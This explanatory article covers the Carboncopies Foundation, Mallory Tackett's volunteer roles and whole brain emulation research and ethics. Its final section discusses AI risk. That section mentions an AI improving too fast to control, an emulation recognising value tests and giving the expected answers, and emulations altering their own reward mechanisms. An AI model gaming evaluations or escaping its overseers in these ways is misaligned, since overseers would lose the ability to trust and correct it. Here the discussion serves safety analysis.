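# Mallory Tackett and the Carboncopies Foundation on whole brain emulation and its ethics

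## Mallory Tackett's documented role at the Carboncopies Foundation

Mallory Tackett has volunteered with the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that awards prizes for preserving brains, and has a research interest in whole brain emulation (WBE). WBE means running a model of a particular brain on a computer, in enough detail to reproduce what that brain does. Mind uploading is the popular name for emulating a person's brain so that their mental life continues on a computer. No one has emulated the whole brain of a human or any other animal.

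The main source on Tackett is *Mallory Tackett*, a short, undated biography on the Brain Preservation Foundation's website, under the heading "Volunteer". It does not mention Carboncopies. Tackett has a bachelor's degree in physics and a background in programming and machine learning, and her research interests "include whole brain emulation and mind uploading". She was studying data science at SMU (which usually means Southern Methodist University, in Dallas) when the biography was posted, but may have left long ago.

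Tackett has been described as a past leader of the Carboncopies Foundation, a volunteer-run non-profit that promotes whole brain emulation, and as a presenter at its workshops. The foundation's newsletters, event pages and staff list do not confirm any title, term of office or appearance.

### How whole brain emulation would work

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the aim of brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's "internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A chatbot trained to answer as a given person would might get every answer right, but it would not be an emulation, because the states that produced its answers would not correspond to the states of that person's neurons. The modeller chooses the level of detail, and may treat each neuron as a simple unit that sums its inputs and fires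 past a threshold, or may add the chemistry of every synapse (the junction where one neuron passes signals to another). Nobody yet knows how much detail is enough. How closely an emulation matches the original, in structure or in behaviour, is usually called its fidelity.

The Carboncopies Foundation's definition also says that the emulation should generate the cognitive experience that the original brain had. This is much harder to check than whether two patterns of neural activity match, because experimenters have no instrument for comparing experiences.

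Anders Sandberg, co-author of the field's 2008 technical roadmap, described whole brain emulation in a statement that Innovation Toronto reprinted as *Can software suffer?*. He said it involves scanning a particular brain's structure, building a faithful software model of its physiology, and running the model on suitable hardware. With the necessary preparation before the scan and testing afterward, the process has four steps: preserving or recording the brain, scanning it, translating the scan into a model, and running and testing the model.

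Brain tissue starts to decay soon after death, so anyone who wants to scan a dead brain has to preserve it first. The Carboncopies Foundation's *June 2022 Newsletter* mentions two methods, aldehyde solutions and high-pressure freezing with liquid nitrogen. Whole brains as large as a pig's can be preserved, and in March 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded its Large Mammal Prize for doing so. That April, Carboncopies held a workshop on how one might emulate a brain preserved at low temperature. Keith Wiley summarised the workshop in *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* (2019).

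Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation, has argued that emulation also needs recordings from living brains, because a preserved brain keeps its structure but has no activity left to observe. The foundation's *December 2021 Newsletter* featured the article in which he makes this argument. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but recordings are needed to show what the neurons do with the signals they receive.

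The foundation's newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), described a MICrONS consortium project that combined recordings of a mouse's neural activity with a map of the connections between its neurons. The researchers showed natural and synthetic images to the live mouse and recorded its neurons by calcium imaging, a technique in which active cells light up. They then cut a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex into thin sections, imaged the sections with an electron microscope, traced the neurons and synapses with machine-learning software and proofread the result. Finally, they aligned the two data sets to match cells in the wiring map with records of what those cells had responded to. In 1979 the molecular biologist Francis Crick had said such a wiring diagram was impossible. A human brain, however, has more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

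A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers have complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

**Translation** is the foundation's term for turning a static map of brain tissue into a working model with the right parameters. These parameters set how strongly and quickly each cell and synapse responds. Microscope images contain some of this information. Nils Eckstein and colleagues, whose work the foundation featured in its *March 2022 Newsletter*, trained a neural network to identify which neurotransmitter a fruit fly synapse releases from cues in the images that people cannot easily see. Modellers must estimate the remaining parameters by adjusting them until the model's activity resembles recorded activity.

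The main problem with this, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 7* workshop, is that the time and data needed for fitting tend to grow exponentially with the number of parameters. If each parameter has ten plausible values, two parameters give 100 combinations to try, and ten give ten billion. If a modeller can split the ten parameters into two groups of five and fit each group on its own, the work falls to 200,000 trials. Real fitting methods are more efficient than trying every combination, but the reason for dividing a brain into parts is the same. But to fit a part separately, a modeller has to know what signals cross its borders, which again means recording from living tissue.

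The worm *C. elegans* is the standard example of how far a connectome falls short of a model. It has only 302 neurons, connected in much the same way in every animal. The Carboncopies Foundation's *July 2021 Newsletter* pointed readers to a method for recording activity across the worm's brain while it moves freely, and to a workshop on why no emulation of it existed. The foundation's *Carboncopies Research* page calls the conversion of brain data into working emulations "almost non-existent", and in December 2025 the foundation wrote that no validated working model of any brain existed, not even of one with a few hundred neurons.

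Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fruit fly brain from its connectome, using a fairly simple model of each neuron, and it correctly predicted some neural activity and feeding responses. Wiring alone evidently constrains behaviour more than the worm's case might suggest, but predicting several responses is still far from reproducing a fly.

A running model needs inputs and something to act on, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat emulation and embodiment as a single capability. The Carboncopies Foundation's *February 2022 Newsletter* summarized work by Charl Linssen and Pieter Lemmens in which the likely bodies are virtual avatars or robots. Testing a reconstruction requires ground truth, the known correct answer to check it against. No one has the full answer for a natural brain, so the foundation is developing the Brain Emulation Challenge around synthetic brains whose wiring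 its researchers already know.

Without such a test, people can easily claim too much. In 2026, after viral posts called a demonstration by the company Eon Systems a "fruit fly upload", the foundation published a rebuttal titled "No, a fruit fly has not been uploaded". Reletter's *carboncopies foundation* listing includes the rebuttal.

### The Carboncopies Foundation

Koene and Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies in 2010. According to the foundation, Koene came to the subject in 1994, as a student in Delft, through a website called the Mind Uploading Home Page. Its author, the software engineer Joe Strout, is now on the Carboncopies team. Koene proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and took part in a 2007 workshop on the subject at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* the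 following year, and Carboncopies has spent much of its time since 2019 revising the roadmap.

The group's first online workshop, on 5 June 2010, was titled "Advancing Substrate Independent Minds". A substrate-independent mind is one that could run on something other than a biological brain. The phrase is still part of the organisation's full legal name, *Carboncopies Foundation For Substrate Independent Minds Inc*, which appears on its profile on the donation site Every.org. By 2011 it had about 25 affiliated researchers and a community of some 200 people. US tax authorities recognised it as a charitable non-profit in 2017. It has no paid staff, and in December 2025 it said its team had nearly 100 people, in North America, Europe and elsewhere.

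The foundation's stated mission is "to identify, facilitate, and conduct the research which will deliver whole brain emulation". It also describes itself as the only organisation devoted to every stage of emulation, from collecting data to validation and ethics. Laboratories and companies with far more money work on single stages, especially imaging. A volunteer group like this can organise workshops, write software and set up benchmarks, but it depends on others for brain data.

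### Offices and appearances

The Carboncopies Foundation's *Meet Our Team* page did not list Tackett in July 2026. It listed Koene as president and chief science officer and Alexander McLin as chair of the board. The Carboncopies Foundation (2024) had already called Koene "our president" in its newsletter for May and June 2024.

It is unclear who was president of the Carboncopies Foundation in 2022. The March 2022 newsletter introduces Koene only as the foundation's founder, and the *November 2022 Newsletter* advertises for an executive assistant to work with an unnamed "President/CEO". Neither issue gives any reason to think this was Tackett in particular. The other 2021 and 2022 newsletters cited above don't mention her either, but they consist mostly of reading lists and volunteer vacancies and rarely name any officer. The Every.org profile also names no officers.

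The team page also says little about former officers. In a testimonial in the Carboncopies Foundation's *Transparency and Trust*, the psychologist Angela Thornton recalls serving on the board for a time, but the team page lists her only as a researcher. Someone who led the foundation for a year or two and then left could easily be missing from the page.

The two foundations also have close ties. Kenneth Hayworth, president and co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation, sits on the Carboncopies board, and the organisations jointly run a journal club and awards for research on reading memories out of brain maps. A volunteer at one might well have worked for the other. This makes the account of Tackett's leadership believable, but confirming it would require a dated document that gives her name and title.

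Her workshop appearances are just as hard to pin down. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Events* page has eleven entries, from January 2018 to June 2024, with dates and subjects but without the names of hosts or speakers:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2018 | Reverse engineering the brain |
| 29 April 2018 | From brain preservation to reconstruction |
| 15 September 2018 | Metaphysics and ethics of WBE |
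| 16 March 2019 | AI safety and WBE |
| 1 June 2019 | Review of the Oxford roadmap |
| 21 September 2019 | Where the roadmap should go next |
| 14 December 2019 | Consciousness |
| 15 March 2020 | Personal identity and successful mind uploading |
| 20 December 2020 | Neural modelling: selection, fitting and validation |
| June 2021 | *C. elegans* as a possible first emulation |
| 30 June 2024 | Neuroethics panel |

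The list of eleven is far from complete. The foundation counts more than 25 workshops in all, and the list omits both the seventh part of the roadmap series and a small workshop that Koene led in August 2024 (Carboncopies Foundation, 2024). Announcements for single events are no more helpful. The one for the *C. elegans* workshop on 20 June 2021 promised recorded interviews with experts and a live panel but gave no names (Carboncopies Foundation, 2021). Tackett may have hosted or spoken at several of these events or at none, and there is no confirmed date, role or subject.

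### Why the foundation wants emulation

Apart from the interest stated in her biography, Tackett has no known statement on what emulation is for or how it might lead to more advanced minds. The foundation has explained its own reasons at some length, but it is not known whether Tackett shares them.

The foundation expects work on emulation to speed up neuroscience and lead to neuroprostheses, devices that take over the function of a damaged part of the brain. Its larger argument is that human brains are limited because they evolved to fit the conditions of 2.5 million years ago, remember unreliably and cannot be backed up. A program, by contrast, often performs better when it runs on a better processor. On this view, a mind that ran as a program could save its state and receive gradual upgrades.

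The point about back-ups follows almost directly from what an emulation is, since anyone who can store a model can copy it. Upgrading an emulated person would be harder. Faster hardware would speed up their thinking, but to improve their memory or judgement, an engineer would have to know which of an enormous number of parameters to change and what else the change would affect. A successful emulation would not by itself provide that knowledge, because one can copy a brain accurately without understanding how it works. It would make it easier to run experiments to gain that knowledge, but the experimental subjects might be people.

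The foundation also wants emulation soon because it believes earlier success would give people now alive a better chance of benefiting. In the same statement, it acknowledges that the technology carries risks and says that access should be universal and fair. Those aims can conflict, because some of the people it hopes to help will die during each year spent checking whether an emulation is safe or has the experience that the foundation's definition requires.

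## Research and ethics at Carboncopies

Checking whether an emulation is correct is also the hardest technical problem left, in the foundation's view. By December 2025 it had concluded that collecting data was no longer the only bottleneck, because electron microscopy had improved so much. That year a team at the Janelia Research Campus and its collaborators published the wiring of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,691 neurons. But recording activity from living brains was still difficult, and no one had yet translated brain data into a validated model of any brain.

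Konrad Kording, who spoke at the foundation's February 2025 workshop, argued that working out function from brain data is fundamentally hard, especially at scale, and may require new measurements at the level of molecules. One reason for the difficulty is that many different circuits can produce the same recordings. A researcher who doesn't already know the real circuit can't tell whether a method has found it or just another one that fits the data.

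### The Brain Emulation Challenge

The foundation's largest research project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, gives researchers test cases with known answers. It was inspired by ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that computer vision researchers used to compare their methods.

In the process the Carboncopies Foundation described in 2024, staff first generate a circuit that does something specific, such as recalling a whole pattern from a fragment of it. They embed the circuit in artificial tissue, with blood vessels and the brain's non-neuronal support cells, and then simulate the experiments a neuroscientist would run on it. The simulations produce virtual microscope images and recordings of activity, with realistic noise. Competing teams receive this data but not the circuit or its function. Each team sends back a working model, staff compare it with the original circuit, and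 the team receives a report of its errors.

An invented example shows how part of the scoring could work. Suppose a synthetic circuit of ten neurons has 20 connections, and a team reports 15 of them plus three that don't exist. Then 83% of the team's reports are right (15 of 18), and it has found 75% of the connections (15 of 20). Eighteen random guesses would find only about four, because ten neurons allow 90 possible one-way connections.

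But those percentages don't show whether the reconstructed circuit would work. Suppose the original stores two memories, using ten connections for each, and the team misses five connections in total. If two or three are missing from each memory, the model might still recall both. If all five are missing from one memory, that memory has lost half its connections and may be gone, but the score is the same. The score also leaves out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, so a team could identify every connection correctly and still build a circuit that behaves wrongly.

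The foundation therefore gives most weight to function. In December 2025 it named behaviour as the primary measure, and similarity in structure and internal activity as secondary measures.

It also accepts that success on synthetic tissue doesn't guarantee success on a real brain. Synthetic tissue contains only what its designers put in, so if real neurons also compute with something the designers left out, a method could score perfectly in the Challenge and still fail on a mouse. A method that fails even on synthetic tissue is unlikely to do better on a mouse, so the Challenge may be most useful for ruling methods out.

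In mid-2024 the foundation thought it was a few months from a proper launch. The site menu on Carboncopies' *Education* page now links to two levels of the Challenge and a form for submitting solutions, but the foundation's home page, *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*, still lists the platform's launch among its goals for the coming year.

### The "uploaded" fruit fly

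In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked around a sandpit, groomed itself and looked for food. A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", as quoted in Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Andregg also called the fly "in our view, a real uploaded animal". He added that nobody knows what its experience is, but that Eon takes the possibility seriously.

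Eon bases its case on the origin of its brain model. Researchers had mapped the model's roughly 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections in a real fly with an electron microscope. Eon claimed a 95% match between the firing of its virtual neurons and that of a real fly's neurons, according to Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading*. Wissner-Gross wrote that the video showed "a copy of a biological brain" moving a body, not an animation or a program trained to imitate biology.

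Carboncopies' reply, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), is mostly about the simulated body. Eon used an existing simulated fly whose software already contained routines for walking and grooming. The brain model switched these routines on and off but didn't work out how to move the six legs. In such a set-up, even the output of a random number generator can end up looking like a fly walking. The surroundings were also so simple that there may have been only one thing to do at each moment. The neurons that lit up beside the fly in the video belonged to a second model, an artificial visual system, not to the one steering the body.

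Other researchers made a similar point by experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, a study published in the journal eLife, they connected a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body and trained the interface between the two to reproduce the leg movements of walking. Because worms have no legs, the ability to walk can hardly have come from the worm's wiring.

All this makes a walking fly weak evidence about the brain model behind it, but it doesn't show that the model is bad. Eon built on Philip Shiu's fly model, which had correctly predicted some neural activity, and the foundation called the demonstration a clever integration of earlier work. Eon's 95% figure is closer to the kind of evidence the foundation wants. How strong that evidence is depends on which neurons Eon compared and what the real flies were doing at the time.

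Carboncopies wants researchers to judge a fly emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. For an upload, it also wants them to check whether the model carries the memories of an individual fly. This standard is stricter than that of the foundation's own Challenge, which puts behaviour first. The difference is partly excusable, because a Challenge circuit has no pre-programmed body that could hide its mistakes. But a synthetic circuit can also produce the right outputs through the wrong internal activity, so it seems odd to treat that activity as essential in a fly emulation and secondary in the Challenge.

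The philosopher Jonathan Birch objected to the phrase "uploaded animal" as well as the evidence. In an article carried by techyes, he said that nobody should ever use the phrase, and that Eon was aiming for whole brain emulation, which leaves out the rest of the animal.

### Which details an emulation has to keep

Any emulation leaves something out. Linssen and Koene (2025), both members of the foundation, argue in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that modellers should decide what to keep by testing how well the emulation functions.

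Extra detail can make a model more accurate, but it requires more measurement, fitting and computation. For example, a digital computer can't simulate a brain continuously, so it updates the model in small time steps, and halving their length typically doubles the computation. If the steps are too long, the simulated neurons start firing in unison when real ones would not. Modellers can't determine from theory alone how short the steps must be, how finely to divide each neuron, or which of the many chemical processes inside cells to include.

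Linssen and Koene propose comparing the emulation with the original person on a large battery of tests. Some would compare network activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely their firing is linked. Others would cover memory, language, motor skills and personal recollections. The battery also includes standard psychological tasks like the Stroop test, where people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. Modellers could then look for the closest match within a given budget. The aim is to match the original person's results rather than to score highly, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should be dyslexic too.

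Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient, and no standard battery exists. They suggest testing straight after the procedure, because people's personalities and goals might change after they leave their bodies behind, which would make a mismatch in the results hard to interpret.

Tests also detect only the losses that someone thought to test for. Researchers proofreading the connectome of a fruit fly larva found signs that the reconstruction had missed some synapses. If synapses store memories, such errors could erase some of a person's past, and an examiner would notice only by asking about the right events.

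The same tests could be used to decide who counts as a person. A being has moral status if others must take its interests into account. Linssen and Koene point out that nobody agrees on which capacity confers this status, though candidates include consciousness, self-awareness and self-motivated activity. Fidelity would be a poor substitute for any of them. An emulation that had lost most of the original's memories would score badly, but people with severe amnesia keep their moral status, and it's hard to see why an emulation in the same condition shouldn't.

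Emulated people would also have less control over their own lives, because they would depend on whoever ran the hardware. Someone who was suffering and wanted to die would have to ask the operator to stop the simulation and destroy the back-ups, and operators' policies on this might differ. An outsider could read an emulated person's thoughts far more easily than a living person's. Linssen and Koene suggest that emulated people could legally own the hardware they run on, as people own their bodies, and that operators could be liable for harm from running them at too low a fidelity. Even if emulated people owned the hardware, someone else would still have to keep it running.

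### The Ethics Framework and the 2024 panel

The foundation is developing an Ethics Framework for whole brain emulation, partly because it had seen AI developers turn to ethics only after deploying their systems. Its *Ethics Framework* page covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. In December 2025 the foundation also mentioned informed consent and researchers' responsibilities over time. The framework is still open for public comment.

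On 30 June 2024 the foundation held an online panel on neuroethics, with audience questions after each topic, according to Carboncopies' *Livestream Event* (2024). Anders Sandberg moderated. The video recording, listed as *Neuroethics of whole brain emulation*, runs for 2 hours and 46 minutes. Neither the listing nor the announcement's text names the panellists, and the foundation's July–August 2024 newsletter had no report of the discussion.

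It is therefore unclear whether Mallory Tackett took part. She is not among the speakers at the foundation's 2018 ethics workshop. According to Carboncopies' *Metaphysics and Ethics* (2018), Michael Cerullo gave a two-part presentation there and then joined Randal Koene, Keith Wiley and Kenneth Hayworth for a discussion. Tackett has made no known statement on the ethics of emulation, and nothing links her to the positions that follow.

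### Consent, access and researchers' duties

The foundation expects emulation to become part of medicine, so it holds that patients are owed informed consent. At present nobody could properly inform them, because no one has ever woken up as an emulation. Linssen and Koene also mention that design decisions in the model could cause mental disorders that don't exist in nature.

A deeper problem is that the emulation can't agree to anything before it exists. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses this problem for "mindclones", which are minds made from a person's donated digital records. It proposes that a guardian, such as a research review board, could consent on the new mind's behalf, and that researchers should put the mind to sleep at the first sign of serious trouble. Parents also have children without their consent,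 but creating an emulation would test an unproven procedure.

How much this matters for brain emulation depends on whether the emulation is the same person as the patient. If it is, the patient's consent covers it, as with surgery. Otherwise, the patient has volunteered another person for an experiment.

The foundation wants emulation to benefit humanity broadly "rather than a privileged few". Linssen and Koene describe how companies might instead sell emulation in tiers, so that people who couldn't afford a good one would live with a mental impairment while the rich thought faster and earned more. Competition might bring prices down, but customers could also be locked in to one operator's hardware. Their main remedy is a legal minimum for fidelity, back-ups and virus protection, which would work like a human right.

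A legal minimum standard raises the price of the cheapest emulation on sale, so a dying person who could have afforded only a poor emulation may get none. It also doesn't stop the rich from buying faster emulations. An operator can speed up an emulation by adding computing power, and someone who thinks ten times as fast as their competitors has a large advantage even if everyone's emulation meets the standard. Public funding might make the minimum affordable for everyone, but only a limit on what the rich could buy would prevent them from gaining this advantage.

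Researchers' duties would begin well before the first human emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, called the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. On one natural reading, an experiment that would be cruel to a mouse needs the same justification when done on an emulated mouse. The foundation's framework covers safety review, transparency and accountability, and the Carboncopies neuroethics forum's topics include the treatment of research animals, "both biological and digital".

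Applying this principle strictly could nearly halt the research. Engineers find faults by running a program repeatedly, and every run of a half-working mouse emulation would count as an animal experiment. But relaxing the principle is risky, since a faulty emulation might suffer in ways that no living mouse does. Eon already faces a small version of this problem. If it takes seriously the possibility that its fly has experiences, it needs to decide whether it may switch the fly off.

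The duties owed to a human emulation might never end, unlike a surgeon's responsibility for a patient. An emulated person would need power, maintenance and back-ups for as long as they existed, perhaps long after the laboratory had closed. The foundation can recommend that laboratories plan for this, but as a volunteer group it cannot require it.

### Whether an emulation would have experience

A philosophical zombie behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. If a patient hoped to live on as an emulation and the emulation were a zombie, the outcome would be no better for the patient than dying, and their family could never tell from its behavior.

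The foundation's answer is a model called Transparent Anthropic Coordinate Transformation, or TACT, which Koene presented to its consciousness journal club. It starts from the claim that we never have access to experience itself, only to reports of it, including those the brain makes to itself. The brain builds a model of the world, puts a model of itself inside it, and relates everything else to that self-model. Because we can't observe the processes that build these models, the self seems to be a basic fact rather than something the brain has constructed. According to TACT, any system organised this way must have a first-person perspective. A faithful emulation would be organised this way, so the foundation concludes that it would not be a zombie.

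TACT may explain why a system would describe itself as the centre of an inner life, but a zombie would make all the same reports, and people who worry about zombies already accept that an emulation would too. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* says that consciousness is primarily about whether it feels like anything to be a system, rather than what the system does. The foundation admits that TACT doesn't explain the fine-grained character of particular experiences, such as the look of red. This leaves open much of what the sceptics are asking about, and the foundation's conclusion that accurate reconstruction is enough goes further than its model can support.

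A related objection is that simulated fire can't burn wood, so a simulated brain can't really think or feel. Michael Ulrich disputes this on the foundation's website, in *How a Simulation of a Person's Mind Can Still Think*. The comparison seems too quick, because a simulated calculator still gives real sums. Thinking may well be like calculating, but it is disputed whether feeling is too. Testing won't easily settle this, because even the tests from consciousness research in Linssen and Koene's battery, such as whether the subject understands scenes from a film, measure what the system does.

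### Whether a copy is the same person

An emulation might have experiences and still not be the person who was scanned. Many people find it easier to believe they would survive if the change were slow. Wiley and Koene argue that the speed makes no difference, and Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading does speed matter* (2015) sets out their reasoning. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's neurons with artificial ones, one each day, and the patient survives. There seems to be no reason to wait a day between neurons, so the surgeons could go faster, and eventually replace them all at once. That hardly differs from destroying the brain in a scan and immediately building an equivalent. Anyone who accepts the slow procedure but rejects the fast one has to say at what speed the patient stops surviving.

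A critic could reply that a difference can matter even without a sharp boundary. Speed matters when driving into a wall, for example, though nobody can name the exact speed at which it becomes fatal. The slow procedure also keeps the brain working as each new neuron joins it, while a destructive scan stops it. Wiley and Koene's argument challenges people who trust only the slow method, but it doesn't prove that either method preserves the person.

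Copying makes the question of identity harder. An operator could start two emulations from one scan, and they would have different experiences from the first moment, so they would soon be two people. Yet if each were strictly identical to the original, they would have to be identical to each other. Ulrich answers in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy* that every copy has the same mental information at the point where it branches off, so all of them can count as "you".

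That is consistent, as long as being "you" no longer means being one particular individual, but it may not reassure a patient who asks whether they will wake up after the scan. The patient wants to know what will happen to them, and hearing that two people will remember being them doesn't obviously answer that. Linssen and Koene assume that identity carries over and leave the objections aside, which is reasonable in a paper about testing. A hospital offering the procedure couldn't do the same, because it would need to know whether the procedure killed its patients.

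## Whether brain emulation would lower or raise the risk from AI

A patient considering emulation would want to know whether the emulation would be the same person, but people concerned about AI care more about whether it would have the same values and judgement. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. People might be unable to stop an AGI whose goals conflicted with human interests. Alignment is the task of making an AI's goals match what people want. Some hope that emulated humans could help with that task, while others think emulation research would bring dangerous AI sooner.

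### The 2019 workshop

The Carboncopies Foundation held a workshop on this disagreement on 16 March 2019. The questions on the event page, *Whole Brain Emulation and AI Safety*, included whether a fast link between a living brain and an AI would make the AI safer, whether an emulation could rapidly improve itself, whether emulation research could speed up AI development, and whether merging emulated people with AI would help.

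A month later, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarised the event and named Mallory Tackett as a panellist and a member of the foundation's board. This confirms both roles, which are missing from the foundation's event list and current staff page. It doesn't show that she led the foundation, whose chairman at the time was Randal Koene. Wiley reports nothing she said, and she has no known statement on AI risk elsewhere. Recordings of the panels are on YouTube.

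Koene opened with a scenario in which AI passes some threshold and then improves too fast for anyone to follow or control. Emulation might reduce the danger by letting people keep up. But an emulated person with bad intentions might gain enormous power, or brain research might supply the insight someone needs to build a superintelligent AI.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations that study existential risk, doubted that emulation would let people keep up with AI. He compared people to horses, which nobody could have made competitive with cars. He also thought emulations might start a runaway process themselves. If an emulated person could gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity, the result might be a highly capable mind that wasn't quite human.

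Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to do better. If he was right, an emulation is less likely than an engineered AI to run out of control, but also less likely to keep pace with one that does. Goertzel worried more about the AI already in use, which he said people used for selling, spying and killing, and he wanted democratic control over it. Wiley disagreed about democratic control, because majorities can treat minorities badly.

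Anders Sandberg wanted the dangers of AI to appear early, while the systems were still weak enough to manage. His worst case was an AI that worked reasonably well until it suddenly became dangerous, when it was too late to do anything. He and Koene concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI developers much. Wiley explained that researchers might copy a brain by reproducing its neurons without working out the algorithms those neurons carry out.

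The speakers were talking more than three years before ChatGPT's release, and Koene, at least, has since put more weight on what AI could learn from the brain.

### Whether an emulation would keep human values

An accurate emulation of a decent person would have good values from the start, whereas an AI company has to give its system good values and then check that it has them. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about one emulation proposal, compares the proposal to OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher and suggests that an uploaded human might come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model. Operators could also copy emulated researchers and run them at faster than human speed, so safety work might keep pace with AI.

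All this requires a very accurate emulation. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, a user whom PulseAugur lists as djbinder points out that most brain models leave out the slow changes in synapses that let a brain learn. An emulation therefore needs rules for those changes, which small chemical differences seem to affect a lot. For example, antidepressants alter emotional processing, and lack of sleep impairs memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly for a few minutes and then drift into a different personality.

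It may also not be possible to choose a trustworthy person to emulate. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so that the first emulations are generic rather than copies of a particular person. This is an informed guess, since Schons led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A generic human mind might well have roughly human values, but it would have no history of good behaviour, which is the main reason to trust one person over another.

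Even if the emulation is accurate, copying it preserves its weaknesses along with its values. A hundred copies of one researcher would probably have the same blind spots, so they would be worse at checking each other's work than a hundred different people. If someone persuaded one copy to do something terrible, the same argument would probably work on the others.

In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, an essay on the foundation's website, Wong (2024) argues that copying a bad person wouldn't make them much more dangerous, because a hundred clones of someone who doesn't understand nuclear physics wouldn't understand it either. That is true at first, but each clone could then study a different subject, and a hundred people with a single aim can do far more than one.

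Wong also expects a malicious emulation running at high speed to get bored, since few people could stay angry for what felt like centuries. An operator could prevent this by restarting the emulation from a saved copy whenever its motivation faded. The passage of time is a bigger problem for a well-meaning emulation. At five times normal speed, it would experience five years for every calendar year, and ordinary people would seem very slow to it. Its values might change, as anyone's might after years of near-isolation. If its supervisors went home for eight hours, it would do 40 hours of work unsupervised.

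Wong argues more convincingly that running many emulations would take so much power and hardware that a would-be attacker would be easy to detect, at least until hardware became much cheaper. Wong also says that early emulation will be open-source and closely watched. Those two aims conflict, because anyone with enough hardware could run open-source code unobserved.

Deliberate changes to an emulation are the biggest threat to its values. An unmodified emulation still has human limits, and its operators or the emulated person would be tempted to remove them. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Carl Shulman, called emulation "not a stable resting point", though she thought it might help people build safe AI. Koene (2011) had similar expectations about minds in general, writing in *Embracing competitive developments* that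 some thinking entities will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms and that humans have already begun to do so. If so, an emulation starts with human values but may not keep them for long.

Developers could save an emulation, make a small change, test it, and restore the saved version if its values had shifted, which nobody can do with living people. This safeguard should work against sudden shifts in values, but less well against gradual ones or against an emulation clever enough to recognise the test and give the expected answers. Restoring the saved version also means stopping the changed one, who may not want to be stopped.

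A flawed emulation might still be safer than an AI that nobody knows how to align. djbinder doubts this, because researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and have put much more effort into making language models safe. That is a fair point, but current alignment methods are unreliable too, and people have thousands of years of experience in judging other people. It is unclear how much of that experience would apply to a person who had been copied, sped up and altered.

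### How emulation research might speed up AI

The research needed to build a whole brain emulation might be dangerous even if the finished emulation were safe. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, another LessWrong post, accepts that a true human emulation could be extremely useful, but objects that researchers would have working models of parts of human intelligence long before they could emulate a whole brain. They might, for instance, discover how neurons change over hours and days as a person learns something new. AI companies have the staff and computers to turn such a discovery into a product quickly. On this view, emulation research does harm until it almost completely succeeds, and most projects that make progress will stop short of that.

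Machine learning could make the problem worse. Researchers who can't measure some part of the brain may train an artificial replacement for it until the whole model performs well. But a replacement that performs well is easier to find than one that works as the human brain does. Each such replacement would make the model more capable without adding to the human likeness that was the reason for trusting it.

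In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) presents emulation as a possible route to AGI. He builds on Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AI developers are using up one-time gains from higher spending and specialised chips. If these gains don't produce AGI by the time a computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion, Koene argues, further scaling is unlikely to be worth the money. Developers would then need new ideas, which might have to come from studying the human brain. He recommends emulation over ordinary neuroscience because it would show how the brain combines several algorithms to do what no single one could.

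Koene meant this as a reason to fund emulation, but someone who fears AGI would see it as a reason not to. It is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion he and Sandberg reached in 2019. AI has kept improving quickly since he wrote, so the stall he wanted to hedge against hasn't happened. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, also listed more accurate and efficient AI among the potential benefits of emulation.

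Wiley explains the 2019 conclusion by saying that researchers might copy a brain without understanding it, but others dispute this. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* takes the opposite view in its title. A commenter on the *net harmful* post compares the brain to a computer chip. The commenter says that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong at full speed by simulating each transistor, so it helps to know the game's logic. If researchers also need to understand the brain's logic to emulate it, they will have to discover something that AI developers could use.

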